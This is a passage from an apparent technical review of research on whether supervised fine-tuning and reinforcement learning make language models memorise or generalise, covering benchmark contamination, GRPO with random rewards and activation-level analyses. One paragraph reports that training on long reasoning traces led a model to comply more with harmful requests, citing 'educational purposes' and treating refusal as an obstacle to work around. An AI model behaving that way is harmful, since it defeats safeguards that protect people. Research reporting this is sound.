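This number, averaged over the training set, predicted test accuracy very well. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems, with many learning rates, training lengths and dataset sizes. The average accounted for 94% and 97% of the variation in test accuracy on GSM8K, and for 95% and 88% on MATH. Final training accuracy was a much worse predictor, since several models solved nearly every training problem but differed greatly on new ones.

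They chose the threshold that gave the best prediction, which makes the result look a little better than it is, but a threshold set on one to three training runs also worked on the others. The relationship is not very surprising, because until a model has memorised a training problem, that problem is almost as new to it as a test problem. Du and colleagues saw the same pattern in small models.

Kang and colleagues made the models begin their answers with "First" or "We know that", which forced them to depart from the memorised text. Accuracy fell much further on problems where it had been low before memorisation than on those where it had been high. So a model can recite the solutions to two problems equally well but be able to solve only one of them without the memorised text.

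This also gives developers a way to choose training data. The researchers picked problems on which the model's accuracy before memorisation was below 75%, had a GPT model write new versions of them, retrained, and repeated. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B needed about half as much data as with random selection to reach the same test accuracy. DeepSeekMath-7B needed about two thirds as much on the easier MATH problems.

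### The case that supervised fine-tuning memorises

The best-known evidence against SFT comes from a comparison with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. The first was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The second was street navigation, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

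They also changed the model's visual input, switching from black to red cards or from New York to other cities. The table shows accuracy in per cent under the changed conditions.

| Task and change | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new commands | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
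| Navigation with images, new commands | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL raised all six scores and SFT lowered all six, although both methods started from the same checkpoint and, in the rule tests, used the same amount of computation. Some of the differences are small. The test in new cities had only 18 routes, and SFT lowered the score by one route, while RL raised it by eleven. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and feedback, but this didn't help either. They concluded that the problem lies in SFT itself rather than the data.

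RL nevertheless depended on SFT in these experiments. The checkpoint had already gone through some SFT. Without it, every RL run on the card game failed because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn useful rewards. RL also could not rescue a model that had gone through too much SFT.

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but they measured failure under a changed rule. In text navigation, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. A model that kept answering "north" when the prompt allowed only "left" and "right" would score very badly even if it could navigate well.

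### Fixed instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this was the problem using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. Training used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test required the numbers 1 to 4 instead. Accuracy under new instructions rose briefly during training and then, in most cases, fell to nearly zero, as Chu and colleagues would predict.

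The researchers then gave the models the new instructions but scored their answers by the old ones. In Sokoban, and for Llama-3.1-8B in the card game, success returned to about the level of the original task. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they had learned to ignore an instruction that never varied in training. This may also explain why Xie and colleagues' models solved almost no puzzles in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Xie and colleagues attribute the failure to the usual association of knights with honesty, but the training puzzles had also defined knights the same way every time.

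Lin and colleagues solved much of the problem by varying the instructions. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves, and the card-game examples used many values for the face cards. Models trained this way did far better with unfamiliar instructions. Chu and colleagues added mistakes and feedback to their data, which varied the attempts but apparently not the rule. That may be why the additions made no difference.

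Lin and colleagues show that better data can prevent the failure, but not that SFT does as well as RL on equally narrow data. Their model had trained on hundreds of sets of commands, so a new set was arguably not a new kind of test. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL-trained models handled the changed rule without such varied training.

Training on varied instructions did not prepare the models for larger grids or a fifth card. When Lin and colleagues also added worked steps to the training examples, the models matched or beat the RL baselines on these tests. However, the steps came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so SFT may have taught the models a method first learned through RL.

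### Longer training and better examples

The strongest case for SFT comes from newer models trained on long worked solutions. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by Qwen3-32B that included its false starts and checks. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on other tasks, and some scores had fallen. After eight passes, most of these scores had risen above the original model's.

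They also trained copies on other kinds of solutions. The table gives percentage accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Training examples | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Long solutions, with false starts and checks | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| Same problems, final write-up only | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
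| Same problems, short human-written solutions | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 |
| Long solutions to an arithmetic game | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 |

The last row is the most informative. In the arithmetic game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and the solutions contain no competition mathematics, science or code. Yet training on them improved the model's mathematics more than training on correct solutions to real mathematics problems did. Ren and colleagues attribute this to habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. The model must already have known the mathematics, and the training made it search longer and use more of what it knew.

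Repeating training examples also improved scores. With the number and size of training updates held constant, eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME and 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0% and 46.8%. Repetition also promotes recitation, so if recitation and reasoning traded off across the whole model, we would expect the model trained on repeated examples to do worse on new problems.

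When the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing and kept writing very long answers, which suggests that it copied the style of the solutions more than the method. Longer training also did not make up for poor data. Lin and colleagues' models got worse with further training when the instructions never varied, and Ren and colleagues saw little recovery with the short human-written solutions.

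The habits carried over to harmful requests. After training on the long solutions, 67.3% of the model's responses to these requests contained justifications such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0% after training on the write-ups alone and 6.3% before fine-tuning. The model also complied more often. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat a refusal as another obstacle to work around.

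SFT did better than GRPO, a common RL algorithm, on all five reasoning benchmarks. Ren and colleagues do not conclude that SFT is generally better, because the two methods used different total amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to how developers set the reward.

### Matching the amount of data

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that many earlier comparisons gave RL far more data. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, RL generated eight attempts at every problem, while SFT normally uses one correct solution per problem. With one solution per problem, SFT matched RL in mathematics but did worse on 12 other reasoning tasks. SFT nearly caught up when trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts closed the remaining gap, perhaps because many of them contain correct steps.

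The best mixture slightly beat RL. It took 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B. Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods used in the solutions, and found that bigger datasets include more rare methods. They think this variety is what helps on new tasks.

Answer format makes some of these scores hard to interpret. On MMLU-Pro, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2%, the RL-trained version 45.7%, and a version fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. Random guessing among the ten options would score about 10%, so the scoring program presumably failed to recognise most of the fine-tuned model's answers. Differences like this affect the averages that Hou and colleagues compare. Their best training data, like Lin and colleagues', also came mostly from an RL-trained model, so the results are stronger evidence that SFT can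 pass on a general ability than that it can discover one.

For vision-language models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has an advantage, but it too proposes changing the data, by filtering the examples used for SFT. On the present evidence, the claim that SFT memorises is too broad. Training on narrow examples, with fixed instructions and no worked steps, can make a skill depend on the wording of the training data, but SFT can generalise well if the solutions are long and varied and the model is capable enough.

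### Changes in the model's activations

Chu, Lin, Ren, Hou and their colleagues judged models by their test scores and written answers, which can't show whether fine-tuning created new mechanisms or changed how the model uses existing ones. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier analyses in which RL left models closer to their starting point than SFT did, but that distance doesn't show what changed. Studies comparing activations before and after training provide more direct evidence.

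*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. It computed two steering vectors for backtracking, one from a base model's activations and one from the activations of a version fine-tuned for reasoning. The two vectors were mostly parallel. Adding either one made the fine-tuned model backtrack, with similar effect, but neither made the base model backtrack. Both vectors worked best around layer 10 of 32.

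The direction therefore existed before fine-tuning, which changed how the rest of the model responded to it. The paper suggests that the direction may represent something more abstract than backtracking, and that the two models may use it for different purposes. So Hong and colleagues' reasoning direction may not do the same job in base and instruct models, even if it separates questions in both. The study is limited because it counted words associated with backtracking, which a model can write without changing its approach.

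Reasoning habits also seem to involve several directions. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) steered two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned to reason at length through SFT on a larger model's outputs. On 50 new tasks, separate vectors increased or reduced backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and the testing of examples. Most of these vectors pointed in distinct directions. The results show how the fine-tuned models represent these behaviours, but not whether fine-tuning created the directions.

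*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues more broadly that base models already contain the reasoning steps and that further training teaches them when to use each one. The study tests this with a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and a classifier based on the trained model's activations determines when to add a steering vector for a particular kind of step. If the hybrid recovers much of the trained model's performance, that suggests the base model already had the necessary abilities.

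However, some of what the trained model learned could enter through the vectors, because the researchers optimise them to make the base model predict the trained model's next token wherever the two disagree. This objection is limited, since a single vector for each kind of step can't carry much mathematics. Ren and colleagues' results with the arithmetic game also fit the view that training mainly teaches when to use each step, though they rest on test scores. Adding the hybrid's vectors at random moments would test this view. If performance improved just as much, knowing when to use each step could not be the main thing that training had added.

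## What reinforcement learning changes inside the model

Chu and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning leads to generalisation and supervised fine-tuning to memorisation, but some of reinforcement learning's most surprising gains may come from memory. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, even though such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. The model also improved when training rewarded wrong answers.

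This model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. Wu and colleagues, who ran that test, argue that training with random rewards led the model to retrieve answers it had already stored. If they are right, this training moved the model from reasoning towards memorisation, and comparing its internals before and after should help explain how.

### Why random rewards do not cancel out

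GRPO, the algorithm in these experiments, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four attempts at 36 + 59 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the rewarded attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. When the rewards are random, training is as likely to raise a token's probability as to lower it, so the changes should cancel out.

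A safety limit called clipping upsets this balance. With a typical setting, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a fifth, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by a fifth. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability. Clipping can therefore stop downward pushes on that token but never upward ones, so random rewards tend to make likely tokens more likely. Wu and colleagues take this explanation from Shao and colleagues and apply it to contamination. If the model has memorised the answers to MATH-500, the right answers are already likely, and random rewards strengthen them once the model has learned the answer format.

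Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They derive limits on its effect and conclude that it gives the model no meaningful learning signal when rewards are random. In their account, clipping lowers the model's entropy, concentrating its probability on fewer responses. This can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the model's most frequent answer is correct. If the correct answer is 95, a model that answers 95 in 60% of its attempts and 85 in the rest reaches 100% accuracy by settling on its most frequent answer, but a model with those proportions reversed falls to zero.

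Chen and colleagues also report that models from the Llama and QwQ families improved with random rewards, so contamination of Qwen2.5-Math cannot be the whole explanation. But Wu and colleagues saw little or no benefit in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards sometimes made models worse. The size of the effect evidently depends on details of training and testing that differed between these groups.

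### Contamination, format and existing skill

Tests with shorter prompts gave further evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500. When given only the first 40% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly for 39.2% of the problems and gave the right final answer for 41.2%. It also completed 5 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, but none from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release.

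Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when they wrapped each question in the official chat template, a fixed conversation layout that the base model had not trained on. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy the model had without the template. They call this recovery memory recall, but adapting to the unfamiliar layout could equally have restored the model's ability to calculate. Shao and colleagues had similarly proposed that training with false rewards brings out useful habits the model already has, such as writing code as part of a solution.

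To separate contamination from existing skill, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation, by combining random numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 problems with five steps each, and separately on 700 with ten. Because the answers often run to many decimal places, the correct reward gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

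If the true answer is 95, a response of 96 earns a reward of about 0.49 and 95.1 earns about 0.95. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with this reward. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, which faded when the problems had ten steps instead of five. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

So random rewards do not improve mathematical ability in general. But besides being new, RandomCalculation's problems differ from those in MATH-500 by needing long chains of exact arithmetic, and a habit of writing code helps little with those if nothing runs the code. A model might have plenty of unused skill at school algebra but none at ten-step decimal calculations. A better comparison would use new problems in the style of MATH-500 and add a random half of them to the model's earlier training data.

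### The trained model's answers and layers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the mechanism inside a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with such false rewards. They classed a benchmark question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and as stable if the model got it right both times.

Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity at several points during training with wrong rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell on the answers but rose on the full text, including the questions. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both measures rose. They call the divergence in Qwen a "Perplexity Paradox" and take it as a sign that the model had begun to bypass reasoning and go straight from the question to a stored answer.

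The pattern is consistent with that explanation, but other causes could produce it. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of the model's own responses and does nothing to preserve its predictions of the question's wording, so those predictions may deteriorate. Any model that becomes more accurate, or just puts more probability on its most likely answers, will also assign higher probability to the right answers.

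Yan and colleagues then used activation patching, inserting the trained model's activations into the original model one layer at a time and measuring how often it answered correctly. Patching the MLP blocks produced correct answers much more often than patching attention. The benefit stayed high through layer 20 of 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18–20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to its signal.

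The drop shows where patching stops working. It is weaker evidence that the trigger lies just before that point, since patches at much earlier layers also worked. Neither Llama nor OLMo showed this pattern, but training had hardly improved their scores, so there was little improvement for patching to transfer.

In one example, the trained model had to find a + b, where a < x < b is the solution to −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8. In one run it found that x lies between −1 and 5 and correctly answered 4. In another it failed to add 1 to the upper limit, got −1 and 4, and answered 3. Under the logit lens, MLP blocks in layers 23–25 promoted "4" even in the failed run, and Yan and colleagues infer that these layers store the memorised answer. But 4 was also the incorrect upper limit the model had just calculated, so the signal might come from that calculation, in which case the example is weak evidence about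 memory.

### Restoring the original weights

A more direct test was to replace the trained MLP weights in selected layers with the original ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on the suspected leaked questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 50 |
| Trained with false rewards | 98 | 88 |
| Trained, original weights in layers 18–20 | 86 | 72 |
| Trained, original weights in layers 21–22 | 92 | 78 |

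Restoring the old weights in layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 on MinervaMath. Accuracy on the stable questions hardly changed. These layers therefore contribute to the improvement, although much of it remains without their new weights.

The trained weights in these layers are not enough to produce the improvement either. When Yan and colleagues kept them only in layers 18–20 and restored the original weights in all other layers, accuracy on the MinervaMath questions was 42%, below the original model's 50%. Keeping them in layers 18–22 gave 46%. They interpret this as evidence of a circuit whose parts depend on one another and on the rest of the network. It could also mean that mixing weights from two versions of a model generally damages performance. Restoring the original weights in three layers elsewhere, such as 10–12, would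 help show whether layers 18–20 have a special role or whether any such mixture lowers accuracy.

The larger problem is the definition of a leaked question. These questions were supposed to be ones the original model got wrong, so it should have scored zero on them, but it scored 78% on the MATH-500 set. Yan and colleagues attribute this to contamination present before training. A simpler possibility is that the model could already solve many of these questions and first failed because of the prompt or an unlucky sample. Such questions would move from wrong to right whether the model learned to retrieve their answers, follow the answer format or make fewer slips.

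Results for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raise the same doubt. The trained model should have answered all 38 of its supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions correctly, but it answered only 15 correctly when Yan and colleagues retested it. With the original weights restored in layers 18–20, it answered one correctly. Restoring the layers had a large effect in both models, but the questions are not a clean sample of memorised items.

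It is doubtful whether MinervaMath is contaminated. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the ending of only one of the 272, close to its score of zero on the newly released LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues count MinervaMath as contaminated because scores on it rose sharply with false rewards, and because the trained model became better at completing the questions in the wrong-to-right group. Yet restoring layers 18–20 reduced accuracy more on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, where the evidence of leakage is much stronger. This would be odd if the layers only retrieved leaked answers.

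On LiveMathBench, accuracy on the wrong-to-right questions stayed at 70% no matter how the researchers changed the layers. Accuracy on the questions that the model had always got right was more sensitive to these changes, the reverse of the pattern on MATH-500. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups of questions. The groups must be small, since LiveMathBench has only 100 questions and the trained model solved 21 of them in a later test. The result is too uncertain to show that the layers have no role in ordinary reasoning.

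### Turning individual neurons up and down

Yan and colleagues also tried to control retrieval by scaling ten neurons in a layer. They favoured neurons that were strongly active and whose output promoted tokens in the correct answer. At layer 18, turning these neurons down lowered accuracy on the contaminated sets by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. The same procedure had no consistent effect on clean questions.

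Because the choice of neurons depends on the correct answer, amplifying them may just push the model towards that answer. In one example, the model had to sum an infinite series of fractions made from Fibonacci numbers. It failed without help, but with the neurons amplified it gave the correct answer, 2. Its written solution listed partial sums that had already passed 2 and were still rising at 2.519, then concluded that they approached 2. The answer plainly didn't come from that calculation, but it could have come from memory, or from neurons that the researchers had selected partly because they promote "2".

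The effect is also small compared with the variation between layers. In a map covering all 28 layers, accuracy ranges from 32.5% to 57.5% in steps of 2.5 points and peaks well before layer 18. Steps of that size suggest a test of about 40 questions, so a 4-point change would be one or two answers. Scaling equally active neurons unrelated to the answer would show how much accuracy varies by chance.

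### A test that intervenes only on suspicious questions

The last experiment by Yan and colleagues addresses part of this problem by selecting neurons with a probe instead of the correct answer. A linear probe at layer 19 gives each question a leakage score. The procedure intervenes only when the score exceeds a threshold that 1% of control questions pass, and it then halves the activity of the 50 neurons that the probe ranks highest. This is meant to audit benchmark scores, since a correct answer that disappears under the intervention may have depended on a shortcut.

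| Questions | Interventions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before training and right after | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.16% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| OlymMATH, easier English set | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

With the intervention, the model got 19 of the 79 MATH-500 questions wrong. Yan and colleagues calculate a p-value of about 0.000004, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop if the model's answers are otherwise repeatable. But the test could not have shown an improvement, because the model had already answered all 79 questions correctly. The other 60 answers stayed correct, so most of the suspicious answers did not need these neurons at full strength.

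The results on newer benchmarks are almost no evidence about whether the intervention spares reasoning. The procedure did not intervene on LiveMathBench, AIME 2025 or OlymMATH, so their scores could not change. The results do show that the probe distinguishes many of the MATH-500 questions from newer ones, though it might do so by their style or difficulty. A proper test would halve the same neurons on all 73 questions that the trained model solved across the four newer benchmarks. If about a quarter of those answers also became wrong, as happened with the 79 from MATH-500, the neurons would be doing something more general than retrieving leaked answers.

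The evidence beyond Qwen2.5-Math is mixed. Yan and colleagues found signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, and its answers emerged through the layers much as Qwen2.5-Math's did. But false rewards had less effect on its ability to complete questions, and patching its activations gave results like those for Llama and OLMo. The mechanism may therefore be specific to Qwen2.5-Math, or to models that have memorised a benchmark unusually well.

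Yan and colleagues describe their findings as a switch between reasoning and memory, and cite Hong and colleagues' direction as a precedent. But they did not measure whether training moved activations along that direction. A group of layers can be important to retrieval even if no single direction in them separates retrieval from reasoning.

### The same direction before and after training

Nabi did compare such a direction before and after reinforcement learning, though with correct rewards. The two models were Qwen3-0.6B and a public version of it that someone else had trained with GRPO on GSM8K. Nabi computed the difference in means at all 28 layers of each model, using the same 400 length-matched questions as before.

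The questions were still perfectly separable after training, with an AUROC of 1.00 at the best layer, but the direction that separated them had turned. Nabi measured the turn with the cosine between the two directions:

cosine = (d_before · d_after) / (length of d_before × length of d_after)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The average over the layers was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. The directions were similar in the earliest layers, but near layer 15 the cosine fell to 0.17, or about 80 degrees. Directions learned by linear probes turned by a similar amount.

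In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the groups differed by (4, 0). If training turned that difference by 63 degrees without changing its length, it would become about (1.8, 3.6). A researcher still using the old direction would see a gap of 1.8 instead of 4, which might still be enough to sort the questions, depending on how widely each group is spread. Nabi computed each AUROC with a direction from the same model, so the results do not test this. The two directions are still related, since their cosine is 0.453, while two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 in size.

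A turn in the direction does not show that the model reasons differently, because rotating all the activations, along with every matrix that reads or writes them, would turn the direction without changing the model's answers. Conversely, in the study of backtracking, the direction stayed largely the same after fine-tuning, but the model responded to it differently.

The reasoning direction may also have turned 63 degrees only because the model's activations changed overall. Nabi compared the two models' activations for identical questions and found an average cosine of 0.987 at the first layer but 0.489 at the last. Measuring how far an unrelated direction turned, such as the one between polite and rude requests, could show whether reinforcement learning had a special effect on the reasoning direction.

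### Training with a fixed direction

In *Reasoning or Memorization? Direction-Aware Diversity Exploration in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) present DiRL, a method that computes a reasoning direction once, before training, and uses it to adjust the rewards in GRPO. If that direction changes during training, DiRL could reward the wrong thing.

DiRL finds the direction much as Hong and colleagues do, using many of the same datasets, but only at the final layer. It also divides problems from MATH into reasoning and memory groups using GPT-4o's scores. During training, the model attempts each problem 16 times. DiRL averages the activations over each attempt and projects the average onto the direction. Attempts with a positive projection count as reasoning and the rest as memorisation.

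DiRL then estimates how each attempt would change the model if training reinforced it. This estimate adds up the attempt's tokens and gives more weight to those whose activations lie further towards the reasoning end. An attempt is novel if its estimated change points in a different direction from those of the reasoning attempts. With one other attempt for comparison, the formula reduces to

novelty = √(1 − cosine²)

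so a cosine of 0.6 gives a novelty of 0.8, and an identical change gives zero. After rescaling novelty to run from 0 to 1 within each group, DiRL adjusts the ordinary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one:

reasoning attempt: reward + λ × novelty

memorisation attempt: reward − λ × novelty

Xia and colleagues give 1.5 as the default for λ, although their list of training settings has 1.0. At 1.5, the most novel correct reasoning attempt receives a reward of 2.5. A wrong attempt can receive 0.5, while a correct attempt on the memorisation side can receive −0.5. DiRL can therefore reward a wrong answer more than a right one, so it matters a great deal whether the direction has classified the attempts correctly.

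DiRL's classification of attempts as reasoning or memorisation looks unreliable. The direction comes from activations at the end of a question, but DiRL applies it to activations averaged over a written solution. DiRL also uses zero as the cutoff without first centring the activations, although zero need not lie midway between the two groups. After training with an earlier method that rewards novelty without using the direction, 54.2% of Qwen3-4B's attempts at AIME 2025 problems fell on the memorisation side. The model seldom solves these problems, so it seems unlikely that it relied on recall in most of its attempts.

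Even so, DiRL did well. Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems and tested them on other questions. The table gives the 4B model's single-attempt accuracy as a percentage.

| Benchmark | GRPO | Novelty without the direction | DiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.4 | 79.3 | 83.0 |
| AMC | 53.0 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.3 | 17.0 | 19.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 18.3 |
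| GPQA | 32.3 | 35.9 | 39.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.7 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, where DiRL's advantage is 2.6 to 6.9 points. The 1.7B model gained less, between 1.2 and 3.1 points on the same benchmarks. Contamination could affect the MATH-500 results, since Wu and colleagues also found signs of memorisation in Qwen3 models. GSM-Symbolic is more informative because its names and numbers are new. On that benchmark, the 4B model scored 93% with DiRL and 85% with the best alternative Xia and colleagues tested. With two extra clauses in each problem, the scores were 82% and 78%.

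Xia and colleagues attribute these gains to better reasoning and less memorisation. Removing any one part of the method lowered the scores, but they did not test a random or unrelated direction in place of the original. Splitting attempts by answer length or confidence might also produce a useful mixture of bonuses and penalties. In the 4B model, the share of attempts on the reasoning side was 60.0% with DiRL, up from 45.8% with the earlier novelty method. However, DiRL rewards the model for moving in that direction, so the share would rise whatever the direction measured.

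Xia and colleagues tested whether DiRL's direction stays stable during training, although Nabi writes that a design like DiRL's assumes a stable direction without directly testing it. They recomputed the direction during training and found that by the end it had turned by only 5.75 degrees in the 1.7B model and 4.86 degrees in the 4B model. The original direction still classified examples about as well in the 1.7B model, where accuracy went from 92.6% to 92.4%, and its accuracy stayed above 84% in the 4B model.

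Two studies of GRPO in the same model family found very different angles, 5 degrees and 63 degrees. Xia and colleagues measured only the final layer, while Nabi averaged over all layers. Xia and colleagues also used a low learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the original model, whereas the training settings of Nabi's public checkpoint are unknown. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the direction's stability depends on how far training moves the model. A developer who relies on a fixed direction can easily check it by recomputing it periodically.

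### New solutions or familiar ones

Correct rewards might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or they might only make it produce more often the good solutions it already finds occasionally. One way to tell is to sample many answers from the original model for each problem. If training only changes how often the model produces each solution, the trained model should not solve problems that the original never solves.

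On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found that the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. It apparently did not need correct feedback to solve them, either because it already could or because it only had to learn the expected format. This suggests that reinforcement learning draws on solutions the model already had, though the gain was small and measured on 100 questions.

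Wu and colleagues found the opposite on RandomCalculation. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually earned a higher reward than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. They conclude that it had learned to extend its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never passed the same mark, so the result may depend on how well a model already does the individual steps.

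However, 16 attempts can miss problems that the original model is able to solve. If it has a 2% chance of solving a problem, it will succeed at least once in 16 attempts only 28% of the time, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256. A trained model that beats the original's best of 16 may therefore have turned a rare solution into a common one. DiRL's results don't rule this out either. Its 4B model solved 45.8% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 32.8% after ordinary GRPO, but Xia and colleagues do not report how many the untrained model could solve.

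Reinforcement learning can still bring a large practical improvement by making a rare solution common, and that improvement can generalise. For example, a model that goes from carrying correctly in 2% of long sums to doing so in 90% will get many unfamiliar sums right, even if training added no new circuit for carrying.
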